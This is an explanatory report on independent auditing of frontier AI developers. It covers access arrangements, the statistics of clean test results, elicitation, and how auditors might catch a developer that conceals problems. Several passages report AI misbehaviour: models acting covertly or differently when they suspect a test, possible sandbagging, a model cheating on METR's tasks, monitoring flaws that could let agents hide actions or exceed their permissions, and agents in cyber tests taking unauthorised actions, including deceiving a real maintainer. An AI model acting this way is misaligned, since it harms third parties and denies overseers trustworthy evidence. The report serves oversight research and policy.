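The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate an audit's conclusion, not the auditor's access. Access is a large part of the rating, but Brundage and colleagues also consider how much the auditor relies on the company's word and how much of the company the audit covers.

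| Level | Access and scope | What it can detect | What it may miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mostly about a particular system | Problems in that system | Problems elsewhere in the company, and errors in what the company supplied | The best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader view of the company | Risks at the level of the company, with less reliance on its statements | Serious deception by the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
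| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Problems that a more trusting audit would overlook | Some serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Any deception large enough to affect the conclusion | Deception too minor to matter | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The boundaries between the levels are still loosely defined, particularly at the top, where nobody has carried out an audit. They call for research and early trials to make audits at the two highest levels possible.

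The scale helps most when an audit finds no problems. If an AAL-1 audit finds that a model can break into the practice network, that finding remains valid however much the auditor took on trust about the rest of the company, but if it finds nothing, the reader has to keep in mind everything the auditor assumed. A regulator could therefore accept an adverse finding from an audit at any level but require a higher level before treating a developer as safe.

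### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, is the deepest that any developer has made public. Six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. An embedded evaluator can therefore hear about a problem in conversation and ask to see the evidence, rather than guess which document to request.

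Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture, or internal design, of its models. According to Clubic, the company worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

Each of these exclusions has an ordinary justification but could also hide something relevant. Without customer data, it is harder to find out how people misuse a product. Legal privilege protects honest conversations with lawyers, but those conversations may include the frankest discussion of an incident. The architecture could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because the chain of thought would then be weaker evidence of what the model was doing. An auditor would want to know this before relying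 on transcripts, but under the present terms Anthropic decides whether to tell them.

Few evaluators will get even this much. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these publicly.
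- The third tier, which so far includes only METR, has employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on evaluations and adversarial testing, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

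Readers can't tell what METR was able to see just from its name on a report. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relies solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. METR had agreed to do this work before the new terms existed.

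The six embedded employees did not produce the November study of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the work had begun well before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. By late November, METR did not appear to have published anything from the embedded team, so it is too early to judge the arrangement by its findings.

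OpenAI moved more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that in mid-October OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedding evaluators. Its narrower agreements followed in November. But it had already run a short trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the company devices they used stayed in the building.

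The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. An auditor needs access after a finding as well as before it, because otherwise the auditor has only the developer's word that it has complied with a binding order to fix something.

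### Can six people audit a laboratory?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Because the six evaluators have employee-level access, Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while trying to design their own evaluations. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, but calls it a pilot and says the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

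Other security specialists in the same article were more enthusiastic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for and hoped it would become standard among frontier developers.

Small teams can find serious problems, although Krell is right about coverage. Two researchers did so at OpenAI in only three weeks. Earlier in the year, according to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Each evaluation covered one part of the company, which is probably why so few people were enough.

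Showing that nothing is wrong is much harder for a small team. Suppose a company runs 40 internal AI systems and the auditors have time to examine ten, chosen at random. If one of the 40 has a dangerous flaw, the auditors have a 25% chance of examining that system. If three have such flaws, the chance of examining at least one of them rises to almost 60%. The auditors could improve these odds by starting with the riskiest systems, but only if they know which those are. A small team that finds no flaws should therefore list what it examined and make no claims about the rest.

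Anthropic's arrangement seems closest to AAL-2. The six can see a great deal of non-public information, can look beyond a single model, and don't have to rely on a report written by the company. No published work yet shows whether they cover enough of the company to reach AAL-2 in practice. They fall well short of AAL-3, because the company withholds whole categories of information from them and six people could hardly examine all its systems and processes. They also have no proven way to rule out deliberate concealment.

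Some improvements would be easy for Anthropic to make. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication of assessments and openness about the limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful to a small team, since an engineer who is worried about a particular system can save the auditors weeks of searching. The interviews in the November study covered a wide range of topics agreed beforehand, but excluded particularly sensitive ones.

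### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. The simplest way to give white-box access is to hand over the weights, and each extra copy could be stolen. An evaluator who can study a company's filters also learns how to get past them. Even gray-box access can leak secrets, because outsiders have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, though they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

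Evaluators are also targets for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that holds secrets from several leading developers would be an attractive target, and a developer might reasonably ask whether a nonprofit can protect its secrets as well as the developer does.

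Trade secrets are harder to deal with than weights, because an evaluator who has learned that a certain training method works will still know it when the next contract begins. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. The most commercially valuable secrets are often also relevant to the risk. For example, an auditor judging how soon a developer's models might become dangerous needs to know about any new method that makes them improve faster.

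McCandlish also gave a safety reason for secrecy. He defended the heavy redactions to METR's November report partly by arguing that explaining what drove Anthropic's speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, but it is an argument against publishing the information, not against showing it to the auditor. Anthropic showed METR most of what it asked for. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

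Deep access also takes up the time of employees the company would rather have doing other work. METR believes the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely were the company's two best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration. They met with METR often and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

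### Showing secrets safely

Developers can address much of the security risk without limiting auditors to black-box access. Under an arrangement called structured access, the developer protects the weights by keeping the model on its own computers and letting the auditor send instructions to it. The auditor might ask for the model to be fine-tuned on a set of examples, or for its activations on a prompt, and receive only the results. This allows many white-box tests, but the developer has to build the tools and the auditor has to trust that they run the right model.

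Sensitive documents can stay on the premises too. Auditors can read them in a clean room, a supervised room with company computers and no way to copy files out. The developer can issue temporary accounts that open only the files an auditor needs, and log what each person looks at. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use on-site reading rooms, escorts and background checks. OpenAI's trial used several of these precautions and the researchers still found serious flaws, so an audit can be useful even under strict security. But staff may be less willing to criticise their employer if an escort sits in on their interviews.

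Researchers hope to use secure enclaves for the most sensitive material. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that can process each party's data without revealing it to the other. A developer could put in its model and an auditor could put in a secret set of test questions. Only the scores would come out, so the auditor would never see the weights and the developer could not train its next model on the questions. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to let a company prove that a statement about its model or data is true without revealing the data. Neither method is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to become more efficient on very large computations, and that existing enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

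Brundage and colleagues suggest two simpler options. A developer could show certain information only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. The second option needs care because the quality of the output depends on the system that produces it, and an auditor would be unwise to rely on the model under audit.

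No technology can stop an evaluator from remembering what a rival developer is doing, so developers and evaluators have to rely on rules for their staff. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that it isolates even from most of its own staff. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. The companies have also discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban seems sensible for a team of six, but it would make staffing difficult if every frontier developer wanted embedded evaluators, because few people have the necessary skills. Constant observation would reduce the auditors' independence more than the ban would, since they could hardly interview an employee privately while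 someone else from the company watched.

Developers will refuse to share some secrets under any conditions. In the November study, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases because it considered the material too sensitive. METR could disclose the withholding, but Anthropic faced no other consequence. A binding audit would need to be stricter and treat a claim as unproven if the auditor could not see the evidence for it. The developer could still keep the secret, but it would have to support the claim another way or release the model without relying on the claim.

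## What test results can and cannot prove

Suppose an auditor with all the access it needs has a model attack a practice network 300 times, and the model never breaks in. One break-in would have proved that the model has the skill, but 300 failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would probably also fail all 300 times. The auditor can calculate how much the failures rule out, but the calculation rests on assumptions that real tests seldom meet.

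### The rule of three

If a model breaks in on a share p of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no break-in in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value of p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

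95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths in their series of endoscopic operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%. Similarly, 300 runs against the practice network without a break-in can rule out a break-in rate above about 1%, but not a lower one.

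Ruling out rarer events takes far more runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact numbers below. The last column assumes that each run takes an hour and that the auditor can do 100 at once.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 12 days |
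| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 4 months |

Even if a model does something harmful in only one of every 100,000 tasks, that adds up to 100 harmful acts a day when people give it ten million tasks a day.

Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or 0.5%, and the model passes a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of 520 prompts without a fault. That result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough to test for common faults but far too few for rare ones.

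A regulator might also want more than the conventional 95% confidence. Kaur considers a regulator that regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, this regulator would need 915 runs without harm. To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one half as high, it would need 9,204, and for 0.01%, more than 92,000. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. A pass mark of "no failures in 500 tests" would therefore be reasonable for a chatbot's everyday faults, but would provide almost no evidence about the risk of a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

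### When runs are not independent or typical

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, like coin tosses. But test writers usually produce questions in families, by rewording a few templates or building many tasks on one practice network. A model that can't get into that network will fail every task built on it for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about language-model tests that ask several questions about one passage, and warns that analysts who ignore the grouping will misjudge how precise their results are.

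A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is how similar the results within a group are. If the auditor's 300 runs consist of 25 on each of 12 networks, and ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The runs are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, but more exact methods also show that grouping weakens a clean result.

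Developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, whose documentation reported a harmful answer on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the documentation did not report how many were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts produce harmful answers, but not how often a user would receive one.

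Test questions also differ from what people actually ask. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference matters less for deliberate attacks, because most of those queries came from ordinary users and the test prompts are supposed to look like an attacker's. But nobody outside the companies seems to have a large collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without one, applying a clean result to real attackers requires assuming that their prompts resemble the test prompts.

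Agents make the problem harder because they can attempt a long task repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical bounds on the chance that an agent completes such a task within a given number of attempts. It warns against treating these bounds as unconditional safety guarantees, because they depend on assumptions that audits do not test and can change greatly if those assumptions change.

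### Elicitation

Even 300,000 independent runs would prove little if the tester had set the model up badly. Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance, such as writing better instructions, connecting more suitable tools, fixing software that crashes halfway through a task, allowing more tokens, or fine-tuning the model on examples. The token limit alone can matter a lot, since results on the UK AI Security Institute's practice networks were still improving at 100 million tokens.

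Mistakes in elicitation nearly always make a model look weaker than it is. For example, a capable model can fail a task because the testers didn't give it a tool it needed. Testers also have to anticipate people who will work on the model for much longer than they did. After release, thousands of users may spend months improving the software around it, and a thief with the weights could work on it for years. A test result therefore gives a minimum for what the model can do, and that minimum rises with the tester's effort.

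Better elicitation can strengthen an audit more than additional runs. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign by skilled testers draws the dangerous behaviour out of an unsafe model 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark would if the harm rate in question were 0.1%. If less skilled testers would have caught the unsafe model only 20% of the time, their clean campaign would hardly change the odds.

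An auditor can measure the testers' skill by having them try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Scientists call this a positive control. If the testers break into that model in only two of ten campaigns, their failure with a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report their testers' success rates on them. A standard for binding audits could require that rate next to every clean result, with little extra work.

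Auditors also have to count their attempts honestly. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, not 100 tests. Kaur considers counting such messages as separate tests the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence.

### How long outside testers get

Better elicitation takes time, which outside testers often don't have. The EU's code of practice says that at least 20 working days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to gather the published figures and then spot-checked them. Some of the more recent ones are these:

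| Model | Released | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
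| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 came close to the European figure. METR first received a version of the model four weeks before release, though its evaluation took three weeks. The list leaves out every model whose developer did not disclose the testing time, so it can't show whether testing periods are getting shorter across the industry. But some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now sometimes get days to study a model where they used to get weeks.

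Limits on access also reduce how much testers can do in the days they have. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model with capped usage, and they reach the cap before they can run a large test. Three days on such a connection could easily be too few for the 2,995 runs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Testers may also receive an early version that differs from the one the developer releases.

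Faced with a short deadline, Apollo Research made the unusual decision to give no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the release due on 5 February, and it expected that designing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. Giving no assessment seems better than giving a reassuring one based on a few hurried tests, but Anthropic still released the model on time. Longer tests can delay a release, which gives developers a reason to keep them short. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies grant access voluntarily. He attributes the short deadlines and limited connections to this.

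### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Test scenarios are often contrived, and a model whose training data includes text about AI testing may recognize them without any plan to deceive.

The clearest measurement of how a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test comes from a joint project between Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The researchers counted how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then edited its written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test. An auditor who had relied on the unedited tests would have underestimated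 the problem by almost half. When the researchers inserted such passages, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Researchers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote down its suspicion in only 0.8%. A newer method that translates internal activity into words detected unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Both methods are experimental, and the gap between their results suggests that nobody can yet measure evaluation awareness precisely.

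The effect on behaviour also varies from test to test. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated several tests, according to the model's February 2026 system card, a document describing a model's tests and known risks. The model became moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but it still almost never blackmailed anyone or sabotaged research. Anthropic points out that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case the original tests might have been a fair guide to its behaviour with real users.

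More realistic tests can reduce evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that when the simulated software was realistic enough, the models did little better than guessing when asked to tell test records from records of real use. Evaluation awareness is therefore partly a fault in the tests, and testers can reduce it if they have enough time and know how developers use their models. It may return as models improve. In its system card for Mythos 5, released four months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness significant and says that the model does not always express it in words.

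A more worrying possibility is that a model sandbags, deliberately doing badly on a test of a dangerous ability, perhaps to avoid the extra safeguards a good score would bring. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 by having another Claude model read 1,000 randomly chosen records of dangerous-capability tests. Researchers then checked the suspicious ones by hand and found no explicit sandbagging.

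The researchers also looked for tasks on which later versions of the model did markedly worse than earlier ones, which might mean the model had learned to hide a skill. They found eight such tasks among about 200. Six had ordinary explanations, such as later versions refusing to answer. The other two concerned weapons of mass destruction, and the researchers suspected harmless variation but had no clear explanation. Anthropic thinks consistent sandbagging is unlikely in current models, but concedes that a subtle and unspoken form "could easily go undetected" by checks like these.

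Running more tests does not solve either problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even 300,000 clean runs show only how it behaves in tests. The rule of three would give a very small upper bound on its failure rate, but that bound would be misleading. Positive controls are also less useful, because results from a reference model that tries its best don't show how testers would fare with one that doesn't. White-box access is a partial remedy. It lets auditors look for internal signs that a model recognises a test, even if its output doesn't mention this, and repeat the test with those signs suppressed.

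A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill to do so whether or not it thought the network was real, so evaluation awareness does not cast the same doubt on this result.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, which METR either times or estimates. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that this does not mean the model can run for ten hours.

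METR had good access for this kind of work. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, and the unedited chain of thought. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbade as cheating.

METR (2026) normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and gave an estimate of 71 hours with an enormous margin of error. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

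The difference is large enough to change how people would regard the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

A law that banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 30 hours could apply the limit to METR's best estimate or to either end of the 95% interval. A cautious legislature might choose the top of the interval, so that a developer had to show that its model was probably below the limit. A legislature more concerned about unjustified bans might choose the bottom, so that the regulator had to show that the model was probably above it.

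| Scoring of cheating | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Limit on the estimate | Limit on the top of the interval | Limit on the bottom of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| As success | Over 270 | Not given | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

Both sides in a lawsuit could cite this table. The developer would say that METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours, and the regulator would reply that METR did not trust that number. A law with a numerical limit therefore has to specify how to score the test and how to treat uncertainty before anyone runs it.

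Scoring cheating as failure makes sense when comparing how well models do honest work. Under a legal limit, however, a model that cheated more would get a lower score and pass more easily. Scoring cheating as success could overstate a model's ability, since a model that exploits a bug in a test may be unable to do the real task. The safest rule is probably to count a test with this much cheating as inconclusive, and not as a pass. That would be hard on a developer if the auditor's faulty software had made the cheating possible, so the auditor should have to fix the test and rerun it promptly.

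METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgment may well be right, but a court would find it much harder to review than a number, and part of the evidence came from the company under examination. Anthropic had to make a similar judgment that month about whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. It decided that the model had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models.

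METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed incidents in its own use of the model and told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This view is reasonable but would be awkward to write into a standard, because developers could hardly accept a rule that counted both bad behaviour and its absence against a model.

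### Tests that cause harm

Live internet access, working tools and no safety filters make tests more realistic and therefore more informative, but they also let a model do real damage, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. In one run, an agent used invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, and it said the set-up did not reflect commercial use.

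These runs gave the institute valuable evidence, which a sealed simulation with no real maintainer to deceive might never have produced. Unauthorised actions occurred in 8% of the runs, often enough for a modest number of tests to reveal the problem. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part. Medical researchers generally need consent before they experiment on people, and a realistic cyber test can involve strangers who never learn of it.

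Even building a harder test can be risky. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a benchmark that required models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would have been cheaper, but it would have meant testing the model on other people's systems.

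After the incidents, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. It said failures in security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed. In Anthropic's later simulations, the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement is also hard for outsiders to confirm, because Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither side has publicly explained why, so it is unclear whether the earlier incidents were the reason.

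A pause is a sensible response to tests that reach strangers' computers, and better isolation would prevent some of the harm. But a sealed test is usually less realistic, and a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Chan doubts that any isolation will hold against a system much smarter than the people who built it. An audit law would need to set minimum standards for containment and specify who pays for any damage. It should also delay a model's release while the relevant tests are on hold. Otherwise, a model that behaved dangerously enough to halt its own evaluation could reach the market with less testing than a safer one.

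## Detecting a developer that conceals

A developer that wants a clean audit can give the auditor false evidence as well as limit the auditor's access. Suppose a developer says that every version of its model runs behind a cyber filter. If an engineer forgot to switch the filter on for one version, the auditor has a good chance of finding out, because nobody tried to hide the mistake and the settings file will show that the filter is off. If managers know about the unfiltered version, they can leave it off the list of systems, hand over a different settings file and choose which engineers the auditor meets. The documents will then be consistent because the same people prepared them.

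An audit that relies on a company's own statements can catch errors but rarely deceit. Brundage and colleagues intend only the top two of their four assurance levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, to guard against deliberate deception. An auditor can want that protection without suspecting any particular developer, because large, respected companies have cheated on official tests.

### What Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory

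Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. In the official test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the pattern and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants, according to the Environmental Protection Agency page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The laboratory's measurements were correct because the cars did meet the limit on the rollers, so repeating the same test would not have revealed the cheating.

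Outsiders found the gap by testing the cars on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. Two of the cars passed the official test in a state laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit except on the mountain route, so road driving alone did not explain the other two cars' excess. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. In a later presentation, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the project at about $69,000. The scandal cost Volkswagen €32 billion,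 according to Bloomberg Law's *Volkswagen EVs Outsell Tesla in Europe a Decade After Dieselgate* (2025).

The gap did not prove that anyone had cheated. For over 18 months, regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. In 2014, Volkswagen's engineers also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel so that it could better detect a test, and the company told regulators that the update would improve emissions and durability. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. As part of the settlement, Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the gap.

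An AI developer could cheat in this way more easily than a carmaker. It runs the model on its own servers and usually knows which account belongs to the auditor, so it could send the auditor's requests to a carefully filtered version and everyone else's to another. Rozenshtein and Brundage call this the "Volkswagen problem". It is separate from the problem of models that recognise tests, because here people at the company arrange for the auditor to see different behaviour.

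One lesson of the Volkswagen case is that auditors need to measure the product in ordinary use, in ways the company can't predict, and compare the results with the official test. Another is that they need a deadline for the company to explain any gap they find, and should retest any claimed fix before accepting it.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

The closest equivalent of the road test is a model-identity test. The auditor sends ordinary-looking prompts through customer accounts that the company can't link to the audit. It then compares the answers with those of the model it examined to estimate whether the same model produced both.

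Most published experiments concern a less sinister kind of fraud, in which a company charges for an expensive model and secretly answers with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to catch this. Asking models to identify themselves worked badly. They often named their model family correctly, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could make them identify themselves as a different model.

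Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. On quantised copies it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of the answers did little better on a smaller model. Its power, the chance of detecting a real substitution, stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate that the researchers had chosen to allow.

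*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test. The auditor runs the claimed model privately and uses it to calculate how surprising each answer from the public service is:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest companies use different settings, which can make a whole batch of answers look slightly unusual. The auditor corrects for this by adjusting the assumed randomness of the model until the scores in the batch average about zero. Answers written by another model tend to remain surprising after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

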